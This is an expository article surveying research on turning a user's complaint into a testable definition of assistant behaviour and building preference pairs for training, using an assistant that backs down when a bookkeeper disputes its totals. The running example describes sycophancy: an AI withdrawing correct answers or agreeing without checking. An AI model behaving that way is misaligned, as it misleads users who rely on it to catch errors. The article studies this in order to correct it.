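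Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic (Claude 3 Opus, 3.5 Sonnet, 3.7 Sonnet, 4 Sonnet and 4 Opus, released between March 2024 and May 2025), five from OpenAI (GPT-4o from May 2024, and GPT-4.1, GPT-4.1 mini, o3 and o4-mini from April 2025), Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro (March 2025) and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025). The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 by how strongly it favored each value, and measured disagreement by the standard deviation of the scores. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 of the more than 300,000 scenarios, and more than 70,000 scenarios showed strong divergence.

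The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models against the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro judged compliance by majority vote. All five models failed in 1.1% of randomly chosen scenarios, but in 5.1% of those where they had disagreed strongly. When the researchers sorted the scenarios by how much these models disagreed, the figure rose from 0.7% at the low end to 9.7% at the high end. Based on these comparisons, the paper claims that such failures were 5 to 13 times more frequent where disagreement was high.

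Five varied answers would normally include at least one acceptable one, so finding none points to a problem in the specification. Some of the scenarios seemed to have no compliant answer. For example, if a user asks for information that could be dangerous but might serve honest research, refusing breaks the principle "assume best intentions" and answering breaks the safety rules.

The count depends heavily on the judges, however. If a single judge's objection is enough to fail an answer, the share of scenarios in which all five models fail rises from 9.7% to 49.4% at the high end. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of 5,000 answers as problematic, while o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36% each. Any two judges agreed on about 72% of answers on average, but some of that agreement would happen by chance. Judges who flagged 40% of answers at random would agree 52% of the time (0.4² + 0.6²). Fleiss's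 kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement P<sub>o</sub> with the chance agreement P<sub>e</sub>:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e} = \frac{0.72 - 0.52}{1 - 0.52} \approx 0.42$$

The researchers call this moderate agreement, and found that most disagreements came from different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent wanted a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the assistant supplied one. o3 approved the response because the curriculum contained no falsehoods, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected that leaving out two well-established theories was a failure of factual accuracy. Which judge was stricter varied from case to case.

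The judges could also unanimously approve answers that differed in ways that matter to users. When a user in danger asked how to build tools for self-defense, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make firearms from household items. Some suggested other ways to stay safe, while others offered no alternatives. The judges passed all of these answers because the specification didn't distinguish between them.

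Zhang and colleagues note in their summary that the values came from conversations with Claude and that Claude models did most of the scoring, so both may be biased toward Anthropic's view of what matters. They also can't conclude that gaps in specifications are the only cause of the divergence, because models differ in their pretraining data and in how developers trained them afterwards. The percentages don't describe ordinary use because the researchers built the scenarios to force conflicts.

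The number of rules a judge model is given at once also affects its verdicts. Liao, Nadeem and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters*, gave judges 57 simplified rules from the Model Spec, first one at a time and then all together. The judges were GPT-OSS-120B and Olmo-3-32B-Think from 2025, and Gemma-4-31B, Muse-Glimmer-30B, GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5 from 2026. In one scenario, an assistant told a parent that melatonin is generally considered safe for a 10-year-old and suggested trying it for a few weeks. Claude Haiku 5.5 found that this broke the rule against giving regulated advice when it was given only that rule, but found no violation of any rule when it was given all 57.

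Depending on the judge, between 65% and 79% of the rules had significantly different violation rates in the two settings, and almost all the changes were towards leniency. The verdict on the whole set contradicted the separate verdicts in roughly 10–30% of scenarios with two rules, and in 40–80% with all 57. Some of that increase is expected because each added rule gives a judge that sees the rules separately another chance to find a violation. But the leniency also appears in comparisons of verdicts on a single rule, where the number of chances is the same.

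Requiring judges to go through the rules one by one made three models more consistent and two less consistent. Training Gemma-4-31B to match its own separate verdicts worked better, reducing its contradictions from 71% to 38% of scenarios. Neither result shows which verdict was right, and lawyers often read one provision in light of others. For developers, though, the inconsistency means that a judge may apply a new behavior definition less strictly in a long list than in a separate test.

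### Code written from ambiguous requirements

These studies of judges all compare one model's interpretation with another's. Code offers a firmer check, because tests can show whether a program does what the task's author wanted. *Clarity Is Not Assumed* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses such tests in Orchid, a benchmark of 1,304 small programming tasks. For each task, a model wrote four ambiguous versions of the requirement, covering lexical, syntactic and semantic ambiguity as well as vagueness. Experts checked the versions by hand for only 328 of the tasks.

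One task in Orchid asks for the product of a number's odd digits, so the right answer for 3526 is 3 × 5 = 15. The vague version asks for "the product of the digits". Most readers would take that to mean all the digits, which gives 180, but the tests still expect 15. A model can therefore fail an Orchid task because it reasoned badly, because it chose a sensible reading that the author didn't intend, or because the text left out something no reader could have guessed.

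The table gives the share of first attempts that passed all tests on the 164 tasks from HumanEval+, an established programming benchmark. The last column shows the range across the four kinds of ambiguity.

| Model | Released | Clear wording | Ambiguous wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 73% | 60–69% |
| CodeLlama 34B | August 2023 | 34% | 27–31% |
| Claude 3.5 | June 2024 | 77% | 46–74% |
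| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | September 2024 | 69% | 60–66% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 81% | 70–79% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 78% | 73–77% |

Across all 1,304 tasks, ambiguity lowered the success rate by an average of 7.2 percentage points. Yang and colleagues conclude that it hurt highly advanced models most, but this conclusion rests largely on the results of GPT-4, the oldest model in the study. On the hand-checked tasks from BigCodeBench, a second benchmark, GPT-4's success rate fell from 45% to between 15% and 17% for every kind of ambiguity. No other model lost much more than 10 points on those tasks. Such a uniform drop suggests that something else may have gone wrong, such as the format of GPT-4's answers. Without GPT-4's results on BigCodeBench tasks, the average loss is about 4.4 points.

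Ambiguity also made the models less consistent. The researchers had each model write five programs per requirement and counted how often two of them gave different test results. On the HumanEval+ tasks, ambiguous wording raised this rate from 14% to 28% for GPT-4, from 7% to 17% for DeepSeek-V3 and from 6% to 22% for Qwen2.5-Coder. Conflicts between programs from different models rose less, from 31% to 36%. Most of those conflicts occurred even with clear wording, so they must have come largely from ordinary mistakes.

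When Yang and colleagues asked models whether a requirement was ambiguous, the answers barely distinguished ambiguous requirements from clear ones. Claude 3.5 flagged at least 94% of the ambiguous versions, but it flagged the clear originals almost as often. For most of the models, about half of the requirements they called ambiguous really were, which is no better than guessing when half of the requirements are clear. Models that flagged an ambiguous version often couldn't locate the problem. On the BigCodeBench tasks with syntactic ambiguity, Claude 3.5 identified the source in only about a quarter of cases.

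All the models in Orchid are now almost two years old or older, so newer ones may well do better. But Dong, Thorburn and colleagues (2026), in *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text*, also found that asking a model to rate ambiguity works poorly. They wrote 20 versions of a university speech policy and had 30 people apply each version to 20 cases based on real campus controversies. A model's ratings of how ambiguous each version was had little relation to how much these people disagreed.

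Simulating the disagreement worked better. Dong and colleagues had GPT-5 (August 2025) write test cases and invent people with opposing interests, then had Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) judge each case from each person's point of view. The resulting ranking of the policies had a correlation of 0.48 with the ranking from real people, where 1 is a perfect match. The researchers call this correlation moderate, and the result comes from a single subject area. A developer could use simulated readers like these to find conversations in which "backs down" causes trouble, but would still have to ask the bookkeeper what she wanted the assistant to do in them.

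## Turning a complaint into a testable definition

After the bookkeeper has explained that she challenges every total, the developer still has to write a definition that a generator and a judge can apply. A usable definition has five parts: the trigger, the unwanted response, the wanted response, the exceptions and the reason. Her complaint, "The assistant backs down whenever I push back. Make it stop," gives only a rough trigger and unwanted response.

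### A sentence template from jet engines

Mavin, Wilkinson and colleagues, in *EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax)* (2009), describe five sentence templates that they developed at Rolls-Royce for the requirements of engine control systems. In their experience, early requirements often forget to cover things going wrong, so they gave these cases a template of their own:

> If *preconditions and trigger*, then the *system* shall *response*.

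The preconditions are optional, but they matter when the same event calls for opposite responses. If a pilot commands reverse thrust on the ground, the control system should allow it, and if the pilot does so in flight, the system should block it. A user's objection also calls for opposite responses, depending on whether the user is right. Since the assistant can't observe that, the definition relies on the outcome of a second check:

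- If the user disputes a factual answer and a second check finds no mistake, then the assistant shall keep the answer and explain how it got there.
- If the user disputes a factual answer and a second check finds a mistake, then the assistant shall correct the answer and say what was wrong.
- If the user disputes a factual answer and the assistant has no way to check it, then the assistant shall say so, without insisting on the answer or withdrawing it.

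The sentence about correcting the answer covers cases where the user is right. The writer of each test conversation knows which side is right, so they can give the judge the correct answer even though the assistant has to work it out.

The template doesn't fit complaints perfectly. In EARS, the unwanted behavior is something that happens to the system, such as a failed sensor or a user doing the wrong thing. The bookkeeper is complaining about what the assistant itself does, and the template has no place for that. The developer should record it separately, because the generator needs it to write the worse answer in each contrastive pair. The full definition might look like this:

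| Part | Content | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The user disputes a factual answer | The complaint, plus a question about what "push back" meant |
| Unwanted response | The assistant withdraws a correct answer, or agrees without checking | The complaint |
| Wanted response | The three sentences above | The developer's proposal, which the user should confirm |
| Exceptions | Disputes about taste; requests the assistant has refused; role-play in which the user asked it to give in | Questions to the user |
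| Reason | The user objects in order to get a second count, and an assistant that simply agrees lets errors through | The user's account of her work |

The reason for the complaint helps with cases that the other parts of the definition don't mention. If a user replies to a total with just "Really?", she hasn't clearly disputed it, but a reader who knows why she objects will see that she wants a recount.

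Mavin and colleagues tested their templates on a section of the European safety rules for aircraft engines. They rewrote 36 requirements as 47 shorter ones, cutting the average length from 37 words to 26. Of the eight kinds of problem they counted, five seemed to disappear, including untestable requirements and omissions, while ambiguity, vagueness and wordiness decreased. However, the researchers warn that they have no evidence of having caught every missing requirement. Similarly, a developer could write a clear if-then sentence about users who are wrong but forget to cover users who are right.

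### Clear wording and faithful wording

A language model can fill in such a template in seconds, and the result will usually read well. *Large Language Models for Requirements Engineering* (2026) tested small, older models, such as Llama 3 and Mistral, on writing specifications. Most scored 4 or 5 for clarity but only 2 or 3 for fidelity.

Models also make wording mistakes that they fail to detect. In *On the Viability of Requirements Generation From Code* (2026), human reviewers found wording faults in 24.5% of the requirements that a model had labeled free of them. One typical fault was packing several requirements into one sentence, which leaves a judge to decide what to do with an answer that meets only some of them.

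A model could avoid some infidelity by asking about whatever the complaint leaves open. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models ask useful questions. It used 419 programming tasks, each with one to three necessary details deleted, and paired each deleted detail with a key question that would recover it and the answer to that question. For example, "the square of A + B" in one of the paper's tasks could mean (A + B)² or A² + B. In each round, a model could ask one question or write the program. If its question matched a key question, it received the answer. If not, it was told that the point wasn't ambiguous.

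The researchers scored the questions with a measure that rewards asking key questions early:

$$\text{TKQR} = \frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i/\log_2(i+1)}{\sum_{i=1}^{\min(n,K)} 1/\log_2(i+1)}$$

Here n is the number of questions the model asked, K is the number of key questions, and h<sub>i</sub> is 1 if question i was a key question the model hadn't asked before, and 0 if not. If a task has two key questions, and a model asks an irrelevant question, then a key one, and then writes the program, it scores 0.63/1.63, or about 0.39. A model that asks one key question and stops scores a perfect 1 even though it missed the other, so the researchers separately measured whether models asked the right number of questions.

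DeepSeek-V3.2 (December 2025) had the best average score, 0.30. GPT-5 (August 2025) scored 0.21 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) scored 0.12. The tasks required 1.65 questions on average, and Claude asked 0.29. Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) asked 2.22, but many were about the wrong things. When a task had two gaps, no model asked about both in more than 8% of cases. Extra reasoning before answering hardly changed how well Claude asked.

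How often the models asked also depended on what kind of rule was missing. Of the models run without extended reasoning, three asked about every missing rule on numerical precision, but none asked about more than one in eight of the missing rules for comparing items. Leaving out what the assistant should do when the user is right is probably more like leaving out a rule of behavior than leaving out a number of decimal places.

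All of these models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may ask more. The models may also have seen the original tasks in training, which would have reduced their need to ask. But when they had the key questions and answers from the start, they wrote correct programs almost as often as with the complete task. The answers were useful, but the models mostly failed to ask for them. It is therefore safer for a developer to check the five parts of the definition and ask the user about any that are empty than to rely on a model to notice what is missing from a complaint.

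### Recognition or persuasion

The developer could also show the user a rewritten complaint and ask if it is what they meant. Mircea, Gevrek and colleagues tried this in *Supporting Stakeholder Requirements Expression with LLM Revisions* (2026) with 26 software students and professionals in Germany. Each participant wrote five requirements for a new programming tool in the form "As a [user], I want [goal] so that [benefit]", where the last part gives the reason. GPT-4o then revised the requirements using information about each person's age, education and experience, and the participants compared the revisions with their originals.

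Participants typically rated the revisions "better" on all four measures: how well the text represented their intent, how readable it was, how clear its reasoning was, and how unambiguous it was. Intent improved the least. For 43% of the revisions, participants reported that the model had added something they considered important but hadn't stated. They found errors in 7 of the 130 revisions (5%).

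These ratings are hard to interpret because someone can give the same rating for different reasons. Suppose a model revises the bookkeeper's complaint and adds that the assistant should "defend its totals with confidence". She might approve because the phrase expresses something she had wanted all along, or because it sounds sensible and professional, though she had never thought about it and would dislike the result.

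The study gives some reason to suspect persuasion. The 10 more experienced participants found six of the seven errors, equal to 12% of their revisions, while the other 16 found one error in 80 revisions. It seems more likely that the less experienced participants missed some errors than that the model made more mistakes with experienced people's requirements. Mircea and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceived quality and that some participants may have deferred to the AI. In *The Specification Paradox*, an essay on software development, Sirqueira and Faciroli (2026) argue that fluent output can look like understanding and make people check it less carefully.

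The same doubt applies to *Analysis of LLMs vs Human Experts in Requirements Engineering* (2025), where people who had submitted project ideas rated GPT-4's requirements as closer to what they wanted than a human expert's.

One way to tell recognition from persuasion is to ask the bookkeeper for verdicts before showing her the definition. The developer could give her half a dozen answers, some of them borderline, and ask which ones she would accept. If the definition then produces the same verdicts, it describes something she already thought. If she changes her verdicts after reading it, it has influenced her. That isn't always bad, since the physician in the interviews by Ferrari and colleagues also changed his objective for a good reason. But the developer should find out why she changed her mind before treating the new verdicts as her intent.

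### How much detail helps

Complaints vary in how much they explain. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) tested how three levels of detail affect how well a model corrects an answer. They took o3's answers to 500 difficult prompts, mostly about programming, mathematics and logic, and used Gemini 3 Flash to plant one error in each, such as a swapped cause and effect or a missing step. Gemini also wrote three pieces of feedback on each answer in the style of a hurried user: one explained how to fix the error, one identified it, and one noted only that something was wrong. Gemini or Qwen3-8B then revised the answer, with or without feedback, and a judge given the correct fix checked the result.

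| Feedback | Errors fixed by Gemini 3 Flash (December 2025) | Errors fixed by Qwen3-8B (April 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Something is wrong | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| What is wrong | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| How to fix it | 95.6% | 80.8% |

Each step up in detail raised Gemini's success rate by about 3 percentage points. For Qwen, a much smaller model, feedback that said only that the answer was wrong added 10 points, saying what was wrong added another 6, and saying how to fix it added 15 more. The order of the feedback levels is more reliable than the exact gaps between them, because the paper gives somewhat different figures elsewhere and tested the two vaguer levels on fewer prompts. Vague feedback can also lower the success rate. When the planted error was a swapped cause and effect, telling Gemini only that the answer was wrong reduced its success rate from about 85% to 80%.

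The bookkeeper's complaint describes what is wrong but not how to fix it. In the experiment this was often enough, because a capable model could work out the missing step or the right cause. But a model can't work out by reasoning alone whether she wants a recount or a lesson in arithmetic, so for complaints about behavior, explaining how to fix the problem probably helps more than it did in the experiment.

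The researchers also looked at feedback from real conversations. A model classified only 47.9% of it as feedback that should apply to everyone who asks the same question. A human reviewer checked a sample of the model's decisions and agreed with 86% of them. For example, someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then adds that it should be vegan has a need that most people asking for pasta recipes don't share. A definition should therefore record whose preference it describes.

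The judge should also see the definition. Don-Yehiya and colleagues took real conversations in which Gemini fixed the problem with feedback but failed without it, and asked a judge which answer was better. The judge, which had not seen the feedback, chose the fixed answer only 34% of the time and tended to prefer stylistic polish. A developer who just asks a judge which answer is better may end up training the model to repeat the fault the user complained about.

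### Pinning down meaning with examples

Some meanings are easier to show than to describe. In *Counterexamples as Feedback for Agent Self-Correction*, Badrinarayan and Parthasarathy (2026) studied this with regular expressions, short patterns that accept some strings of characters and reject others. Gemini 3 Flash wrote a pattern for each of 30 English descriptions. A program tested each pattern on 24 strings, half of which the pattern should accept. If a pattern failed, the model received up to four of the strings it had got wrong, marked as wrongly accepted or wrongly rejected, and tried again.

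With counterexamples, the model solved 90.0% of the tasks within four attempts. It solved 16.7% with a single attempt, 23.3% when the researchers told it only how many tests had failed, and 26.7% when they just asked it to correct itself. The counterexamples made each attempt more useful by showing whether the pattern was too broad or too narrow, and they didn't increase the average number of attempts.

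Counterexamples can convey requirements that a description leaves out. One description specified strings that contain "dog", a character or a numeral. The model's first successful pattern accepted any string with "dog" in it, as most readers would expect. After further counterexamples, the repaired pattern accepted "dog" but not "hotdog", a distinction that the word "contains" doesn't convey.

The 90% figure somewhat overstates how well the method works, because the counterexamples came from the same 24 strings used to judge success. With up to seven attempts, the model solved all 30 tasks, but when the researchers searched for strings near the edges of each pattern, seven of the 30 still failed after extra rounds of repair. Examples settle only the cases they show and perhaps similar ones, so a wrong definition can still match all of them.

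A counterexample to a complaint's definition is an answer that the user finds acceptable but the definition prohibits, or the reverse. Suppose the draft definition is that the assistant must never change a disputed answer. The developer can show the bookkeeper a conversation in which the assistant accepts her valid correction. She approves of this answer even though it violates the draft, so the draft is too broad. The best conversations to show her are borderline cases, such as one in which the assistant replies, "You may have a point, but I still get 42." She can also review the finished training data later, but changing a sentence takes less work than replacing thousands of examples.

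Krishnan, Goyal and Savelka (2026), in *Towards Spec Learning*, automated the step from examples to a written specification. Their method starts with a short instruction and 20 pairs of answers, with the preferred answer in each pair marked. A language model proposes rules that might explain the preferences. The system merges similar rules, tests them on pairs it hasn't used, and ranks them by how often they apply and how accurate they are. Another model turns the top-ranked rules into a specification of 150 to 300 words, which goes into the prompt of an unchanged model.

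The researchers compared this with training the same model, Qwen 2.5 32B (September 2024), by DPO on about 1,000 pairs. The table gives the share of prompts on which a judge model preferred the first option, so 0.50 is a tie.

| Preferences about | Specification vs. unchanged model | DPO vs. unchanged model | Specification vs. DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code with planted bugs | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.82 |
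| Psychotherapy answers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| General helpfulness | 0.55 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Average of seven datasets | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.75 |

The specifications beat DPO on average in direct comparisons, but the two did equally well against the unchanged model. On general helpfulness, the verdicts are inconsistent, because DPO improved more on the unchanged model but still lost to the specification. Krishnan and colleagues acknowledge that the judge was unreliable on some datasets, and they had no human raters.

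The output is useful to a developer handling a complaint mainly because it is text. The bookkeeper can read the specification and strike out a rule that the model inferred from a coincidence in the 20 pairs. The rules can also make a judge more accurate. When a judge counted how many rules each answer followed, it picked the preferred answer 81% of the time on average, up from 77%, with a large gain on code security and small losses on two other datasets.

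### From code to manners

Much of this evidence comes from programming, where a test can show whether the result is right. In the regular-expression study, a reference pattern could classify any string automatically, so it was possible to produce as many counterexamples as needed. But only people can judge whether an assistant gave in too easily or sounded too stern. Each judgment takes time, and people may disagree, as the bookkeeper and the student would.

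Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran into this problem when they tried to plant errors in creative writing. Human reviewers confirmed that the altered answer was wrong in 92% of the sampled technical answers, but in only 59% of the creative ones. On real conversations, the judge and a human barely agreed on whether a revision had fixed the problem (a kappa of 0.24, compared with 0.81 on the planted technical errors).

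Spec learning also did worst on general helpfulness. Krishnan and colleagues attribute this to the variety of requests in that dataset, which no short set of rules could cover. Their results on psychotherapy answers support this explanation, because the specification did well there even though those preferences are a matter of judgment. However, the judge gave a usable verdict on only about 30% of the pairs. If variety is the main difficulty, a single complaint is a fairly good candidate for a short definition, even when it concerns manners. The developer would still need the user's verdicts to know whether the definition is right.

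### What a failure says about the definition

A definition that passes every check on paper may still fail in use. *From Failure to Alignment* (Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues, 2026) proposes a framework, REAL, that treats failures as evidence about the requirements as well as the system. It builds on Zave and Jackson's idea that a requirement follows from a specification together with facts about the world. A failure can therefore mean that the assumptions about the world were incomplete, that the requirement was unclear or unrealistic, or that the system doesn't do what it must to meet the requirement.

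Suppose the retrained assistant adds up a long column, gets the wrong total, checks it when the bookkeeper objects, makes the same mistake again and politely stands by its answer. There are at least three possible diagnoses:

- The definition assumed that a second check is usually right, and for long columns it isn't. The assistant needs a calculator.
- The definition didn't require the check to use a different method. The developer needs to rewrite it.
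- The assistant only claimed to have checked. It needs better training examples.

More training on the existing definition would help only with the false claim. In the other two cases, it would make the assistant more likely to defend wrong totals.

REAL also separates valid failures from spurious ones, which occur outside the conditions the system was meant for. If a user asks the assistant to play a shopkeeper who gives in when customers haggle, a judge might mark the answer as backing down. The right response is to add an exception to the definition without changing the assistant.

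Bennaceur and colleagues demonstrated the framework on a simulated car that was meant to brake for pedestrians but kept failing to detect children. A larger detection model was more accurate but slower, so the car braked too late at short distances. Training on 1,000 examples of child pedestrians eliminated the collisions in normal weather, while 50 examples of failures made almost no difference. Braking gently whenever the detector was only slightly confident reduced collisions with children from 100% to 8% of runs. The team also rewrote the requirement to state how far the car must be able to see for its guarantees to apply.

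The demonstration involved no real stakeholders and did not compare REAL with other ways of working, and the researchers have not yet applied it to language models. The demonstration shows that the procedure can be carried out, but not that it finds the right diagnosis more often than an experienced developer would. The assistant's developer can at least start by reading the failed conversation with the bookkeeper and asking her what the assistant should have done.

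## Building pairs of better and worse answers

After the bookkeeper approves the definition, the generator produces a better and a worse answer to each in-scope prompt. In one prompt, a user asks for the sum of 118, 46 and 75, the assistant correctly replies 239, and the user writes, "Are you sure? I get 229." The worse answer apologizes and agrees on 229. The better answer adds the numbers again, shows the steps and reports 239.

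Language models can produce such pairs in four main ways:

| Method | What the two answers share | Intended difference | Other likely differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revision | The prompt and much of the text | The fault and its correction | Anything the reviser adds or polishes |
| Opposed instructions | The user's prompt and the model | The behavior named in the instructions | Other habits that the model connects with those instructions |
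| Judged samples | The prompt, the model and its instructions | How well each answer fits the definition | Anything else the judge favors, such as length |
| Stronger and weaker model | The prompt | General quality | Length, style and knowledge |

### Revising a faulty answer

In the method of Stephan and colleagues, the model first answers an in-scope prompt as it normally would, which gives the worse answer. The same model then receives the prompt, its answer and the user's feedback. It writes two or three sentences about what needs to change, then a new answer that keeps everything important from the old one. The new answer is used as the better one, without anyone having to compare the two.

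The labels are useless or wrong when the revision doesn't fix anything. If the assistant had already stood by 239, the reviser would have nothing to correct, and the two answers would differ only in incidental ways, such as an extra sentence. If the reviser misunderstood the complaint, the revision might be worse than the original. A developer can catch both problems by keeping a pair only if a judge finds the fault in the original and not in the revision.

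### Answering under opposed instructions

In *RLCD*, Yang, Klein and colleagues (2023) had one model write both answers to a prompt, following opposite instructions. To make an assistant less harmful, they put a short description in parentheses just before each reply. The two descriptions could differ by a single word, "harmless" or "harmful". They automatically labeled the answer written under the positive description as better. For the bookkeeper's complaint, the descriptions might be "reports the total it finds" and "reports the total the user wants".

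The researchers recommend wording the two instructions as similarly as possible, so that the answers differ in the intended attribute and little else. They found this was often more worthwhile than strengthening the contrast, because training amplified the contrast anyway.

Researchers also use opposed instructions to extract persona vectors, a technique from 2025. A persona vector is a direction in a model's internal activity that corresponds to a character trait. To find it, researchers run the model with system prompts (standing instructions at the start of a conversation) that call for the trait and with others that don't, then take the difference between the average activity in the two cases. *Steering at the Source* (2026) lists pairs of such prompts for several traits, including sycophancy. In one pair for evil, both prompts begin "Respond with a mindset that", but one goes on to describe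 harming and manipulating people, while the other describes promoting their wellbeing. Adding or subtracting the vector while the model runs changes its behavior without training.

An instruction can affect more than the trait it names. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) tested vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, that weren't built to reduce sycophancy. The selected roles reduced a measure of sycophancy 68% as much as a purpose-built vector did in a Gemma model, and 98% as much in a Qwen model. Instructions to use a slightly more skeptical tone might therefore also make an assistant agree less, and vice versa.

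Giving a model opposite instructions for the two answers does not guarantee that the answer meant to be better actually is. *Direct Large Language Model Alignment Through Self-Rewarding Contrastive Prompt Distillation* (2024) points out that a model may misunderstand its instructions and that its output is partly random. The paper's method therefore has the model score both answers before training.

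### Letting a judge choose

In the method used for Constitutional AI, a model answers the same prompt twice under the same instructions, and a judge picks the better answer. The two answers differ only by chance, so many pairs don't contain one answer with the unwanted behavior and one without it. If the assistant backs down 70% of the time, it backs down in exactly one of the two answers in 42% of pairs (2 × 0.7 × 0.3). If it backs down 95% of the time, that falls to 9.5%.

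The judge still has to choose when both answers have the fault. In an example from Yang and colleagues, a user wanted to ruin someone's reputation and both answers helped, yet the judge clearly preferred one. The researchers compared this method with their own, which uses opposed instructions to produce the two answers. In one comparison, LLaMA-7B, a small model from 2023, wrote the answers and acted as the judge. A reward model trained on the judge's choices agreed with people about which answer was less harmful only 36% of the time, worse than guessing. One trained on pairs from opposed instructions agreed 52% of the time, barely better than guessing.

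The advantage of opposed instructions shrank with a larger model. The researchers had a judge relabel the pairs that opposed instructions had produced, then asked GPT-4 to compare assistants trained on the original labels with assistants trained on the judge's. On harmlessness, GPT-4 preferred the assistant trained on the original labels 86% of the time with LLaMA-7B, but only 55% with LLaMA-30B. For story outlines, it preferred the assistant trained on the judge's labels 64% of the time with LLaMA-30B. Today's judges are far more capable than LLaMA-30B, so opposed instructions are probably now more useful for producing contrasting pairs than for labeling them.

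### Pairing a stronger model with a weaker one

A developer can also have a stronger and a weaker model answer the same prompt and mark the stronger model's answer as better. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) showed that this can improve a model that is already about as good as the stronger of the two. The researchers trained Tülu 3, an 8-billion-parameter model, to prefer answers from Qwen 2.5 3B over answers from Qwen 2.5 1.5B. Its average score on 11 benchmarks rose from 57.2 to 63.4, although the 3B model scored only 57.5. Training on the original Tülu 3 preference data, which relied on much larger models and a GPT-4o judge, had resulted in a score of 63.0.

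The Allen Institute for AI used this method for its Olmo 3 models, pairing answers from Qwen3 32B with answers from the much smaller Qwen3 0.6B. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) reports that training a 7-billion-parameter version to imitate the 32B model's answers lowered its average score from 70.3 to 64.5. Training it to prefer those answers over the 0.6B model's raised the score to 72.9.

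A large enough gap between the better and worse answers also mattered when the answers were judged. When the Olmo team updated an older method of judging answers from several models, the new data worked no better than the old, probably because all the models were now good. The average score rose from 55.4 to 57.4 after the team included answers from weak models and always used the lowest-scoring answer as the worse one. Adding pairs from the stronger and weaker Qwen models raised it to 60.4.

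A gap between the two answers doesn't always help. When Geng and colleagues paired answers from a 72B model with answers from a 32B or 14B model, training on the pairs made Tülu 3 worse. Tülu 3 became less likely to produce either answer, and the researchers suspect this was harmful because even the "worse" answers were much better than what it could write.

When a complaint is specific, this method's main drawback is that it doesn't target the fault. A larger model may add more accurately than a smaller one but give in to users just as often. The pairs then wouldn't teach the bookkeeper's assistant to hold firm.

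### What the pairs teach

Stephan and colleagues worked out what a model learns if one source writes all the better answers and another writes all the worse ones. Let π<sup>+</sup>(y|x) be the probability that the source of the better answers gives answer y to prompt x, and π<sup>−</sup>(y|x) the same for the source of the worse answers. Their ratio, ρ(y) = π<sup>+</sup>(y|x)/π<sup>−</sup>(y|x), measures how much more often the better source writes y. If someone sees two answers, y and y′, without knowing which source wrote which, Bayes' rule gives the probability that y is the better one:

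$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{\rho(y)}{\rho(y) + \rho(y')}$$

If r(y) is the logarithm of ρ(y), the right-hand side equals σ(r(y) − r(y′)), which is the Bradley-Terry model that DPO assumes. The reward implied by the pairs is therefore

$$r(x,y) = \log\frac{\pi^+(y|x)}{\pi^-(y|x)}$$

plus a term that depends only on the prompt and makes no difference. An answer earns a high reward if the better source writes it much more often than the worse source does, regardless of why.

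Multiplying the reference model's probabilities by exp(r/β), as in the derivation of DPO, gives the best model for this reward:

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\left(\frac{\pi^+(y|x)}{\pi^-(y|x)}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

When the assistant's own unrevised answers are the worse ones, π<sub>ref</sub> and π<sup>−</sup> are the same, and the formula simplifies to

$$\pi^*(y|x) \propto \left(\frac{\pi^+(y|x)}{\pi^-(y|x)^{1-\beta}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

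Suppose the assistant can only cave in or hold firm. It originally caves in 70% of the time and holds firm 30%, while the revised answers cave in 20% of the time and hold firm 80%. With β = 0.5, the formula becomes (π<sup>+</sup>)²/π<sup>−</sup>. This gives 0.2²/0.7 ≈ 0.06 for caving in and 0.8²/0.3 ≈ 2.13 for holding firm, so after rescaling, the trained assistant holds firm about 97% of the time, well above the 80% in the revised answers. It would hold firm exactly 80% of the time with β = 1, and only 57% with β = 2.

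The same thing happens to unintended differences. Suppose 30% of the original answers and 60% of the revised ones are curt, whether or not they hold firm. With β = 0.5, the trained assistant would give the bookkeeper her recount, but it would be curt 84% of the time.

The general formula also suggests why pairs from two mediocre models can improve a better one. Suppose an assistant holds firm 80% of the time, the model that writes the better answers holds firm 60% of the time, and the model that writes the worse answers 40%. Training the assistant to imitate the better answers would make it worse. But with β = 0.5, preference training would ideally produce an assistant that holds firm 95% of the time, because the training rewards the difference between the two models. Geng and colleagues proved a similar result for logistic regression, a much simpler kind of model. Their proof assumes, among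 other conditions, that the mistakes of the two models supplying the pairs don't reinforce those of the model being trained.

These figures describe where training would end with unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model. Developers usually stop well before that. The derivation also assumes that the two sources write their answers independently, which isn't quite true of revisions because the reviser starts from the worse answer. Stephan and colleagues confirmed the formulas in a simulation with 100 possible answers and independent sources.

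An experiment by Geng and colleagues shows how strong the amplification can be in a real language model. Llama 3.2 3B normally wrote an average of 5.9 sections with bold headings per answer. After the researchers trained it by DPO on pairs in which the better answer always had three such sections and the worse one had two, it wrote an average of 81.1, turning almost every word into a heading. When they labeled the two-section answer as better instead, the average fell to 1.1. When both answers had three sections, it barely changed, at 6.1. Training the model to imitate the three-section answers lowered the average to 4.4.

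### Keeping everything else the same

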